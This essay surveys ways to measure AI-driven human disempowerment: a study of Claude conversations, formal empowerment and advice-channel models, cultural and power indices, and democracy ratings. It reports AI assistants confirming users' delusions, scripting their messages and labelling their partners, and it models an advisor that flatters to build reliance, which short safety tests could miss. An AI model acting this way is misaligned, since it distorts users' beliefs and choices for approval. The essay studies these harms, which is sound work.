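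*Metrics to Track Human Influence*, an entry in an online map of research gaps, calls for economic, cultural and political measures of disempowerment. It lists only two existing resources, which suggests how young the field is. They are *Gradual Disempowerment* itself and the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Anthropic reports how people use its own AI.

The most ambitious plan is the Gradual Disempowerment Index. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that his co-author Deger Turan and some others "are trying to make" it. Turan runs the forecasting platform Metaculus. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes a similar measure for American democracy, which the platform builds from forecasts on 153 questions. More than a year after the interview, there is no sign of a published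 Gradual Disempowerment Index.

Duvenaud says the difficulty is that one has to define what it means for a group to want something, and then say what would have happened if it had wanted something else. He also doubts that conventional statistics measure the right things. He told Wiblin that the fraction of people in work might not really matter. He would rather have a forecast of a future newspaper headline, or of a leader's encyclopedia entry, and he and several colleagues are trying to find out whether AI could write reliable ones. They are training a language model only on text from before 1930, so that they can ask it about the 1940s and compare its answers with what happened. If the method works on the past, they would use it with a current model to forecast the 2030s. Such forecasts could cover things that statistics offices don't count, but headlines are much harder to compare from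 year to year than a labour share.

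## Measuring disempowerment in real conversations with an AI assistant

Duvenaud and Douglas have also worked on a measure that needs no forecasts. With Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic, they looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They wanted to measure whether people stay in charge of their beliefs and decisions while they use AI, which adoption figures don't show. They published the results in January 2026 as *Who's in Charge?*.

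Anthropic sells Claude and supplied the conversations, so it would presumably prefer low rates of disempowerment. Two of the researchers, Duvenaud and Douglas, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and might be quick to see it. Outsiders can't check the ratings because the conversations are private, but the researchers published their rating instructions, so another AI company could repeat the work on its own data.

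### What counts as disempowerment

In the study, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions go against her values. The researchers give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might press her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she doesn't really believe that. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her position, and she submits it because she is short of time.

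Losing a skill, such as navigating without GPS, does not in itself count as disempowerment. Deferring to someone else does not count either, if the result fits one's own values.

Transcripts rarely show what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about the illness. The doctor could use this control to disempower the patient, though most doctors don't.

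### How Claude rated the conversations

The sample was 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these none, mild, moderate or severe for its potential to distort beliefs, value judgments and actions. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a personal crisis.

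To check Opus, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 cases and was within one level in 96%. This is decent agreement for such subjective categories, but 50 conversations are far too few to show how often Opus makes a rare mistake. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

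### What people did

To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations, with illustrative phrases that were not exact quotes. In one group, people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to someone they were dating. Claude gave them the exact messages, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. People appeared to send the messages unchanged and came back for the next one.

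In another group, people called Claude "Master" or a similar title, asked its permission for everyday decisions and said it knew better than they did. Others told Claude that relatives or government agencies were watching them, and Claude confirmed it, sometimes in capital letters. Claude also called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and advised users to leave them. Users had usually asked for these judgments and rarely argued with them.

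In some transcripts, people who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back to say they immediately regretted it, or that "it wasn't me". Opus found signs of such regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that people had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048%. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message have no particular reason to tell Claude.

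### What a rate of 0.076% means

Opus rated the potential to distort beliefs as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. The severe rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but above one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Rates varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall rate can therefore fall when more programmers sign up, even if the rate for each topic stays the same.

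In the researchers' hypothetical example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases a day. The number of people affected is much harder to estimate. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who had one a day would have about a 24% chance of at least one severe case in a year. But the study did not follow people from one conversation to the next, so the 1,140 severe cases might come from 1,140 people or from a few hundred heavy users of Claude.

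Classifier error matters a great deal for a category this rare. Let *p* be the true rate of severe conversations, *s* the share of them that the classifiers catch, and *f* the share of all other conversations that they wrongly rate severe. The rate they report is

reported rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The researchers did not measure *f*. The table shows what the true rate would be for several values of *f*, assuming the classifiers catch 90% of severe cases.

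| Other conversations wrongly rated severe | True rate | Severe cases a day in 100 million | Severe ratings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084% | 84,000 | 0% |
| 2 in 10,000 | 0.062% | 62,000 | 26% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 0.029% | 29,000 | 66% |
| 7 in 10,000 | 0.007% | 7,000 | 92% |

The false alarm rate can't be much above 7 in 10,000, because false alarms alone would then exceed the reported total. But even at a rate of 5 in 10,000, most of the cases the classifier labels severe would be false alarms. A check on 50 conversations is too small to detect errors this rare, since even if it found no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 6%.

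The study itself contains evidence of such errors. Among 539 conversations that Opus marked for treating the AI as an authority, the second most common pattern was the reverse, in which people made Claude call *them* "Master". Many of the wrong ratings are probably moderate cases that Opus rated one level too high, though, which is less serious than rating a harmless conversation as delusional. The researchers say their figures are not precise estimates. A better check would be to have people rate a few hundred of the conversations that Opus called severe, with the users' permission, and report how often they agreed with Opus.

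### The rise during 2025

Anthropic deletes most conversations too soon to study trends, but it keeps them longer if users rate them with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers therefore ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025.

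The rise came at about the time that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, and a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Conversations on high-risk topics became more common, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within those topics. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people who rate conversations may also have changed. For example, as Claude got better at programming, fewer programmers may have had failures to complain about, which would leave a larger share of personal conversations among those rated. The researchers are right not to choose between these explanations. The figures show a change among rated conversations, but there may have been no change among the rest. Anthropic could settle this by running the same classifier on a random sample of ordinary conversations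 every month.

### Why approval is a misleading measure

About 80% of the rated conversations got a thumbs up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions. Ratings were well below average when people had visibly acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but above average when people appeared to have adopted a false belief. Low ratings therefore reflect only the harm that people notice, and unnoticed harm can even come with higher ratings.

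This is a problem for any company that trains its assistant on approval or uses approval to choose between versions. Suppose a company tests two versions, and one more often tells people that their suspicions about a colleague are correct. If people like hearing this, that version wins the test, even if nobody at the company intended it to. Goodhart's law predicts this once approval becomes the target.

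However, companies do not usually train assistants directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They often train a *preference model* to predict which answers people would prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were about as disempowering as replies chosen at random. This is somewhat reassuring, since the raw ratings suggested a worse result, but it also means the preference model did not discourage disempowerment.

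It is also debatable whether all these replies are bad. In one test case, an overwhelmed person who hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the assistant to "just decide for me". The researchers compare two replies, both of which say to eat first. They count the one that only gives instructions as supporting disempowerment, and the other as avoiding it because it adds that the person knows best. The preference model scored the instructions higher, and many people in that situation would prefer them too. The researchers accept that high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer. A company could check whether the wish lasts by asking people again a month later whether they were glad of the advice.

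### Empowerment as channel capacity

A more formal approach starts with what a person is able to bring about. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's *empowerment* as the channel capacity between its actions and later states of the world. Channel capacity is a term from the theory of communication, where it means the most information that a line can carry. Here the line runs from what someone does to what happens afterwards:

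empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

*A* is the action and *S* the later state. *I*(*A*; *S*) is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the available actions.

Suppose a commuter asks an AI agent to book either the early train or the late one. If it always books the train she asked for, she has 1 bit of empowerment. If it books the other train a quarter of the time, she has 0.19 bits, and if it ignores her request and tosses a coin, she has none. If it always books the opposite train, she again has 1 bit, because she can ask for the train she doesn't want. With two actions and two outcomes, empowerment is zero exactly when Dahl's *M* is zero, which happens when her choice doesn't change the probability of either outcome.

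But empowerment doesn't measure whether anyone wants the outcomes. A prisoner who can choose among eight colours for his cell wall has 3 bits of empowerment, while a voter who alone decides whether to close the prison has 1. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, also call empowerment hard to compute. They propose an objective for AI systems based on how many goals a person could reach. For each possible goal, they square the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, so that reliable options count for more. The sum of these squares, *X*, is a rough count of the goals she could reach, and her power is log₂ *X*.

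They then combine people's scores in a way that penalises inequality. In the simplest version, a society does worse the larger the sum of 1/*X* over its members. Two people with 4 goals each give 0.5, while one person with 15 and another with 1 give about 1.07, which is worse even though they have twice as many goals in total. An average could hide a large group of people with almost no power.

### The advice-channel index

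Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, considers an AI that can only talk, which seems safe because people can ignore it. His model, published in August 2026, tracks the fraction ε of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. Each round, ε changes to

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where δ is how fast reliance fades and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. The index compares what the person could have secured alone at the start with what she can now expect under the advice. It has three parts:

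index = loss from past steering + loss of guarantee − credit for helpful advice

The "guarantee" is what a person could still secure if the advisor worked against her. In Oberman's smallest example, she repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. Alone, she would always choose the hard task. If ε has reached 0.19 and the advisor recommends the easy task, she can expect only 0.81 per round. If it recommends the hard task, she gets the full 1 and the index is zero, but her guarantee is still 0.81. The guarantee is the more informative measure of human influence because it doesn't depend on which task the advisor happens to recommend.

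The advisor in the model is rewarded for approval, and reliant users are assumed to approve more. Suppose a flattering message lowers approval by 0.1 now but raises it by 0.01 in every later round, and the advisor values each round at 95% of the one before. In a 15-round session, the later gains from flattery in the first round are worth about 0.097 to the advisor, less than the 0.1 it loses. With 16 rounds they are worth about 0.102, so the advisor gains by flattering. A safety test with short sessions could therefore miss behaviour that appears in longer ones. Oberman shows that a fixed cap on ε limits the loss of guarantee, and that wiping the advisor's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, though neither measure repairs harm that has already happened.

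The thumbs data fit the assumption that reliance raises approval, but they don't establish it, because the same people might have rated other replies just as highly. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, and it ignores changes in what people want, so it is of little use for studying the distorted value judgments that *Who's in Charge?* tries to detect.

### Why nobody has calculated either for a society

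For a narrow task, one could estimate ε by experiment. A navigation app might choose at random which of two equally good routes to recommend. If 80% of drivers take the northern route when the app recommends it and 20% take it when the app recommends the southern one, ε is 0.6. Dahl's formula gives the same value for the app's power over the drivers.

No method that simple works for a country, because calculating empowerment would require knowing what would follow from every combination of actions its people could take, including untried ones. A million citizens with one yes-or-no choice each have 2 to the power of a million possible combinations. Adding up individual scores doesn't work either. In a majority vote among 1,001 people who vote at random, each voter changes the result only about one time in 40, so each has very little empowerment even though they determine the result together.

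The advice-channel index has different obstacles. It needs a single scale of what the person values, which a divided country doesn't have. It also needs an estimate of what people could secure without AI, which is easiest to make before they start using it and gets harder as they lose the habit of managing alone. Oberman adds that the officials who would enforce a cap on influence also use AI, and describes his guarantee as "per-relationship, not systemic".

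### What individual data can show about institutions

Individual conversations can show that people are handing over the judgments that institutions depend on. A legislator who asks an assistant which side of a dispute is right, and votes accordingly, has given up influence over the state as well as over her own opinions. The researchers suggest that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. If so, distortions in single conversations would spread into the economy and culture. One could look for this by applying the same ratings to officials' or editors' conversations at work, but the study covered consumer accounts and did not link conversations to jobs.

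The same data can miss a complete loss of influence over institutions. Suppose a tenant understands her rent increase, knows what she thinks of it and writes her own letter to the council, where an automated system files it unread. She is fully empowered under the study's definition, which covers how she perceives, judges and acts but not whether anyone responds. The researchers say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

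Even when conversations distort people's views, the rates don't record the direction. If an assistant misleads 100,000 voters about a referendum, half towards each side, the errors may largely cancel out. If it misleads all of them towards the same side, the errors could decide the result. The rate per conversation would be the same in both cases.

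## Two proposals to combine the indicators into one index

A dozen separate indicators are hard to follow, so two recent papers propose ways to combine them into a single score, called a composite index. The AI Power Disparity Index would compare the power of the groups that shape AI, and the Cultural Human Influence Index would measure how much control people still have over their culture. Neither paper calculates its index for any country, but the designs are worth examining because, before they have any data, the builders of a composite index make many of the decisions that determine its results.

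### How to build a composite index

The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It divides the work into ten steps:

1. Define the construct and divide it into parts.
2. Choose indicators for each part.
3. Estimate the missing data.
4. Check which indicators move together.
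5. Convert the indicators to a common scale.
6. Weight and combine them.
7. Test how much the results depend on the earlier choices.
8. Go back to the individual indicators to see what drives each score.
9. Compare the index with other measures.
10. Present the results.

Estimating missing data is risky because the missing values may differ systematically from the reported ones. Households with high incomes, for example, are less likely to report them, and according to the handbook, no statistical test can detect such a pattern. If the companies that leave most decisions to AI are also the least willing to say so, an index that gives them the average score of the other companies will overstate how much influence people have in them.

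**Scaling** puts percentages, hours and counts into the same units. The most familiar method gives the worst country 0 and the best 1:

scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

This makes every score depend on which countries are in the sample. In the invented example below, the index is the plain average of two scaled indicators. Country A scores higher than country B until country D, which has a very low share of human-made content, is added to the sample. D widens the range of that indicator, so the scaled gap between A and B on it shrinks from 1 to 0.25, and B then scores higher than A although nothing has changed in either country.

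| Country | Human-made content | Labour share | Index without D | Index with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 52% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 70% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| C | 80% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| D | 10% | 55% | – | 0.25 |

A worse problem for human influence is that if all four countries lost ten points on both indicators next year, and the builders recalculated the minimum and maximum, every score would stay the same. Ranking the countries would hide the loss too. An index meant to detect a worldwide decline therefore needs end points, or "goalposts", that stay fixed when the data change.

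**Weighting** determines how much each indicator counts. Most index builders weight them equally, which the handbook says can disguise a lack of evidence for any particular choice. Equal weights also favour whichever part has the most indicators. Kulveit and colleagues list four for the economy and three each for culture and the state, so the economy would make up 40% of the index just because it has one more indicator.

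Builders can also ask experts to divide a budget of, say, 100 points among the indicators. The handbook recommends this for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because a longer list can cause the experts "serious cognitive stress". Or they can derive the weights from the correlations in the data. Some of these methods give little weight to an indicator that doesn't move with the rest. That would be a mistake here, because an indicator that falls while the others hold steady may be the only sign of trouble.

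**Aggregation** is the formula that joins the scaled indicators. With weights *w* that add up to 1, the two usual ones are

weighted sum = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

weighted geometric mean = *x*₁^*w*₁ × *x*₂^*w*₂ × …

In a weighted sum, weights work as exchange rates between indicators, though people tend to think of them as statements of importance. If elections have a weight of 0.4 and songs 0.2, a two-point gain in human-made songs makes up for a one-point loss in how well elections work. The geometric mean responds to percentage changes, so a loss is harder to make up for when the score is already low. With equal weights, raising one score from 0.30 to 0.33 increases the index as much as raising another from 0.80 to 0.88. The OECD handbook points out that this gives countries a stronger reason to work on their weakest area.

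Both formulas allow some trade-offs between indicators. Builders who think that no number of songs can make up for a broken election can instead use a method that only compares countries indicator by indicator, and ranks one country above another if it is ahead on enough of them. But this method ignores the size of each lead, and it takes a great deal of computation when there are many countries.

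**Sensitivity analysis** repeats the whole calculation with other indicators, scales, weights and formulas. The spread of the results shows how uncertain each score is, and the analysis identifies which choice causes most of the spread. If a country can rank anywhere from 5th to 40th depending on the weights, its published rank mostly reflects the builders' opinions. The handbook found in 2008 that very few studies considered this uncertainty.

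### The AI Power Disparity Index

The AI Power Disparity Index comes from Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a conference paper from 2025. They start from Dahl's account of power and describe each relation between an A and a B by six dimensions. Suppose A is a technology company and B is a university:

- **bases**: what the company can draw on, such as money, data and computing power;
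- **means**: how it uses them, for example by hiring professors or funding projects;
- **scope**: what it can affect, such as the university's choice of research topics;
- **degree**: how much it changes the probability of each choice, which is Dahl's *M*;
- **cost to A**: what this influence costs the company;
- **cost to B**: what it costs the university to go along or to refuse.

A seventh dimension, the domain, is the number or importance of the actors that A has power over. The paper proposes at least four groups of actors:

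| Group | Examples of bases | Examples of means | What it might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | Its role in teaching and research | Training researchers, shaping peer review | Companies' research priorities |
| Civil society, including the general public | Its own data, public attention, policy expertise | Audits, lawsuits, campaigns | Whether companies follow standards |
| Technology sector | Money, data, computing power, AI models | Hiring, research funding, access to models | What academics study, which laws pass |
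| Government | The capacity to buy AI | Laws, norms and standards | How companies build and sell AI |

Four groups have 12 relations, because each group can have power over each of the other three. With six dimensions, that makes 72 entries to measure. Kim and colleagues suggest that the technology sector might need splitting into ten actors, which would raise the total to 936.

They have few concrete indicators to put in those entries. One is the number of press releases an actor issues, as a sign of its means of influencing the political agenda. They admit that this measure is imperfect. A company that prefers to lobby ministers privately may not issue any press releases. Most of their other examples describe kinds of power, such as funding research, but give no way to count them.

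The paper provisionally finds that the largest disparities are between the technology sector and everyone else, and that the sector is gaining. This may well be true, but the evidence is cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models, which are all bases of power. Kim and colleagues themselves list reducing power to resources as a common mistake in measuring it. Cheaper hardware could also help universities and small firms catch up, so these trends don't establish who has gained power over whom.

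#### How experts would complete the design

The paper recommends choosing the indicators with a version of the Delphi method, which questions experts in several rounds without telling them who said what. The organisers would recruit people from all four groups, starting with their own contacts and then looking for whoever is missing, such as staff of small technology companies. In the first round, they would ask broadly what the index should capture. Later rounds would cover the actors, dimensions, indicators, data sources, missing data and publication schedule. After each round, the organisers would summarise the ideas and how much support each had, continuing until the answers stopped changing.

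Anonymity is particularly useful here because the experts have power over one another. A campaigner may be reluctant to contradict a famous professor, and the professor may hope for a grant from a company represented on the panel. The experts still have an interest in the outcome, though. One from a technology company can argue anonymously against every indicator that would make the company look powerful. Answers can also stop changing because people are tired of the questionnaire. Publishing the indicators that the panel rejected, along with the reasons, would help.

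#### The case for an index of power

Kim and colleagues argue that democracies depend on spreading power among many groups, and that citizens need some way to see whether AI is concentrating that power. They also argue that indices have changed policy before, and cite the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which American competition authorities use to judge whether a merger would leave too few firms in control of a market. The index is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. Four firms with 25% each give 2,500, while one firm with 70% and three with 10% each give 5,200.

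The comparison with that index makes an index of power look easier to build than it would be. Market shares are all percentages of the same thing, while an index of power would have to combine measures as different as a company's computing power and a charity's lawsuits. Kim and colleagues call a single number for an actor's total power "futile", since the dimensions may not be comparable. They plan instead to publish a profile of each actor, a set of numbers for each relation, and a written report, so their index would be closer to a dashboard. This seems the right choice, but it weakens the appeal to famous single numbers.

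The index also would not measure human influence as a whole. It defines power as a relation "among human actors" and, by design, excludes the power of algorithms themselves. If the leaders of a company, a ministry and a university all began to follow whatever their AI systems recommended, the disparities in power between these leaders could stay the same while all of them lost influence. The index would be useful for finding out which people control AI, but finding out whether anyone controls it would require another measure.

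### The Cultural Human Influence Index

The Cultural Human Influence Index is much closer to a formula that someone could calculate. It is part of *Memetic Capture*, Subramanyam Sahoo's workshop paper from June 2026. The index is a weighted sum of four scores between 0 and 1:

index = *w*ₚ × production + *w*ₛ × selection + *w*ᵣ × participation + *w*_d × diversity

**Production** is the share of people's attention that goes to works made mainly by people. If AI makes 20% of the music a country listens to, measured by listening time, the country's music score is 0.80. The total is a weighted average of the scores for music, films, news and so on.

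**Selection** is the share of decisions about what to show or promote that have meaningful human oversight, weighted by each channel's audience. Oversight counts only if someone has the authority to override the algorithm and there are records of overrides happening often enough. This is stricter than requiring only a person's sign-off, but a platform could still meet the standard by having an employee swap two songs every hour. It's also unclear whether the score counts the choices of a listener who ignores the recommendations and picks her own songs.

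**Participation** is time spent with people divided by all time spent with people or AI. Three hours with friends and one with a chatbot give a score of 0.75, but so do 30 minutes with friends and ten minutes with a chatbot, so the score doesn't measure loneliness. The paper also claims that a companion app with more varied cultural styles would score higher on participation, but the formula includes only time. If the variety made the app more attractive, the score would probably fall.

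**Diversity** compares the variety of AI's output with that of people's output, across languages, artistic traditions and values. It measures variety with Shannon entropy, which is 2 bits for four equally common languages and 1 bit for two. If a country's people write equally in four languages and AI writes equally in only two of them, the score is 1 bit divided by 2 bits, or 0.5, out of a maximum of 1.

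Suppose a country has the following scores in two successive years:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Selection | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Participation | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Diversity | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Weighted sum, selection 0.4 and the others 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

With equal weights, the index stays at 0.75 even though human selection has halved, because AI output has become more varied and people spend slightly more of their social time with one another. These gains exactly offset the loss. The geometric mean falls, but only by 8%. Giving selection twice the weight of the other scores also lowers the index, but whoever builds it would have to know in advance that selection needed the most attention.

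In a simple sensitivity analysis that treats every possible set of weights as equally likely, the weighted sum falls from the first year to the second for about 47% of them and rises for the rest. The geometric mean falls for about 64%. Whether the index shows that people have lost influence over this country's culture therefore depends mainly on who chose the weights, even though nobody disputes the four scores.

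*Memetic Capture* would leave the choice of weights to citizens' assemblies. Each jurisdiction would draw its assembly's members by lot, with guaranteed places for minority cultures. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that weights are value judgements, since citizens have a better claim than statisticians to make them. But it makes countries much harder to compare. In the second year of the example, a country whose assembly chose equal weights would score 0.75, while a neighbour with an identical culture would score 0.66 if its assembly gave selection double weight. The second assembly could also raise its country's score to 0.75 just by switching to equal weights. The paper calls for a worldwide dashboard of these indices, which would need a common set of weights alongside the local ones.

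### The cultural index as regulation

The proposal would legally require companies whose AI systems reach a large enough audience to report the systems' effect on the four scores every quarter. If any score fell by more than a set number of points within 12 months, regulators would have to hold a review, and the companies would have to justify themselves. The companies would also have to keep their systems' diversity score above a minimum. The assemblies would choose both the number of points and the minimum.

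Because this trigger applies to each score separately, it would detect the fall in selection from 0.60 to 0.30 in the example, even though the total is unchanged. This is a strength of the design, but it also means that the regulator can do this part of its work without the composite index.

The trigger reacts only to fast declines, which is a serious flaw in a rule meant to prevent gradual disempowerment. Suppose an assembly sets it at 5 points and human production falls by 4 points every year. If the measurements are accurate, a score of 80 would drop to 40 in ten years and to zero in twenty without a mandatory review. The paper sketches a proof that cultural harm cannot spread undetected to the economy and politics for longer than the trigger's period, but the proof relies on the assumption that any such harm lowers a score by more than the trigger amount in that time.

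*Memetic Capture* does mention "warning thresholds" for the scores, which would require assemblies to review their own rules. If these are fixed levels, a slow decline would eventually cross them. But the paper gives no values for them, and reviewing an assembly's rules is a weaker response than requiring companies to justify what they have done.

A lower trigger would be a poor remedy because it would produce so many false alarms. Suppose nothing is really changing, but each of the four scores has an independent random error each year, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A 5-point trigger would then fire by chance about one year in seven, and a 3-point trigger nearly every other year. Adding a second trigger for the total loss since a fixed year would be better. If set at 10 points, it would hardly ever fire by chance in a given year, and it would catch the 4-point annual decline in the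 third year.

The diversity minimum has a different problem. Its score measures the diversity of AI output, so it can rise while people produce less. Suppose a country's people write songs in four languages, and AI switches from writing equally in two of them to writing equally in all four. The diversity score rises from 0.5 to 1. If human production falls from 0.80 to 0.30 at the same time because the new AI songs are popular, the equally weighted index doesn't change.

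The score can also rise because human culture gets poorer. If people stop writing in two of their four languages, the human baseline falls from 2 bits to 1, and the score for unchanged AI output in the other two rises from 0.5 to a perfect 1. A company could then meet the minimum by waiting for human culture to become less diverse. Sahoo partly concedes this, saying the assemblies would have to recalibrate the minimum if AI reduced the diversity of human culture. Comparing AI output with a baseline from a fixed year would be simpler, although someone would have to update the baseline occasionally, since cultures also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

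### What a single score is good for

The best argument for a single score is the history of the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, years of schooling and income per head. Amartya Sen later recalled that his friend Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist who created the index, wanted one number as crude as gross national product but more reflective of how people live. Sen was sceptical of combining so much into one figure, but came to accept that a table of separate statistics would never get as much attention as a single number. Kim and colleagues credit the HDI with widening economic policy beyond growth and income.

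A single score also makes it easier to compare results and harder to excuse bad ones. With ten separate indicators, some will nearly always be improving, and a minister can talk about only those. This is harder with a total whose formula was settled before the results came in. Kim and colleagues also cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose. On average, developers disclosed more after it appeared.

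But opposite situations can produce nearly the same total. The OECD handbook gives the example of UNDP's Technology Achievement Index, on which Finland scored 74 and Japan 70. Finland scored 19 for patents and 100 for university enrolment in science and engineering, while Japan scored 100 for patents and 36 for enrolment. A minister in either country who saw only the total would not have known what to work on. A prominent ranking also gives governments a reason to pursue a higher score for its own sake, as the World Bank found with its Doing Business ranking.

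UNDP and UN Women, the UN's agency for women's rights, recently chose two indices over a single number. In *The Construction of a New Twin Set of Indices on Women’s Empowerment*, Azcona, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) propose a Global Gender Parity Index, which compares women's results with men's, and a Women's Empowerment Index, which measures how well women are doing in absolute terms. They found that earlier indices were hard to interpret because they mixed these two kinds of measurement. A measure of equality gives a perfect score whether 5% of both women and men finish school or 95% do.

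Rwanda, for example, came 6th out of 146 countries on the World Economic Forum's Global Gender Gap Index in 2022, largely because so many members of its parliament were women. On UNDP's own Gender Inequality Index for 2021, it came 93rd out of 170, largely because many women died in pregnancy or childbirth. Women and men were almost equally likely to be in the labour force. Both rankings were partly right, but neither showed whether a low rank meant that women were behind men or that life was hard for everybody.

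The Women's Empowerment Index takes ordinary averages within each of its five areas, such as health or decision-making, and a geometric mean across them. A high score can therefore make up for a low one in the same area, but not easily for a low one in another area. The ordinary averages also prevent a zero on one indicator from making the whole index zero, a problem Azcona and colleagues had encountered in earlier versions. The same compromise would suit an index of human influence well, and its areas could be the economy, culture and the state.

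Even a carefully designed formula can include odd judgements. The Women's Empowerment Index gives a full score for women's share of parliamentary seats at 75%, so a parliament with equal numbers of women and men scores 0.67 out of 1. National averages can also hide large differences. In Brazil, about 95% of women in their twenties from the richest fifth of households had finished upper secondary school, compared with 39% from the poorest fifth.

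The index also tracks income closely. Across 114 countries, its correlation with the logarithm of GDP per head is 0.83, so income accounts for about 69% of the variation in the scores. This is not necessarily a fault in a measure of women's empowerment, but it would be a problem in an index of human influence, which would have to show a loss of influence even while GDP grew.

The Cultural Human Influence Index also has a gap, because its scores for production, selection and participation are all relative measures that compare people with AI. A dictatorship that banned AI and employed thousands of censors to decide what everyone may read, watch and sing would get a perfect 1 on all three, because people would make and choose everything and citizens would talk only to one another. To tell this country apart from a free one, researchers would need a second, absolute index of how often ordinary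 people's choices change what gets made and shown, regardless of whether AI or censors make the other decisions.

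## Democracy ratings, and governments with reason to distort them

Democracy ratings come close to such an absolute index for the state. They estimate how far citizens can choose and restrain the people who govern them, and are the longest-running attempt to measure citizens' political influence. Freedom House, an American non-profit, has rated countries since the early 1970s. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, produces the most detailed ratings, which cover 202 countries and territories and go back to 1789.

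### How V-Dem turns expert answers into scores

V-Dem asks its 4,200 scholars and other experts narrow questions about countries they know well. For example, they rate how free and fair a particular national election was on a scale from 0 to 4, with a written description of each step. V-Dem typically gets answers from five or more experts for each indicator.

These experts often disagree by almost a full point, so V-Dem combines their answers with a statistical model instead of simply averaging them. It assumes that each expert perceives the true level with some error, then picks a step on the scale according to personal cut-off points. If a strict expert always answers 2 where a lenient colleague answers 3, V-Dem attributes the gap to their different standards and doesn't take it as evidence about the country. It also gives less weight to experts whose ratings often move in the opposite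 direction from their colleagues' ratings. The result is a best estimate with a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true value if the model is right. The interval is usually wider when the experts disagree more.

V-Dem then combines the estimates into indices. Its Electoral Democracy Index has five parts, which Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), describe. Two of them are matters of record: the share of adults with the right to vote, and whether voters elect the country's leaders. The other three are freedom of association, freedom of expression and clean elections, and these rely on the experts. The formula is

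index = ½ × (product of the five parts) + ½ × (their weighted average)

In the weighted average, each of the two factual parts counts half as much as each of the others. Suppose a country scores 1 on both factual parts and 0.8 on association and expression, but only 0.2 on clean elections because officials rig the count. Its high scores on the other parts, including the right to vote, don't make up for the rigged count, because the product is only 0.13 and pulls the index down to 0.41, well below the weighted average of 0.70.

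### What the 2026 report found

The best-known V-Dem figures come from its Liberal Democracy Index, which also measures the rule of law and the power of parliament and the courts to check the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Thirteen of the democracies and eight of the autocracies are so close to the dividing line that the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. Democracy was declining in 44 countries and advancing in 18. Compared with ten years earlier, freedom of expression was worse in 44 countries and better in 11, and elections were worse in 22 and better in seven.

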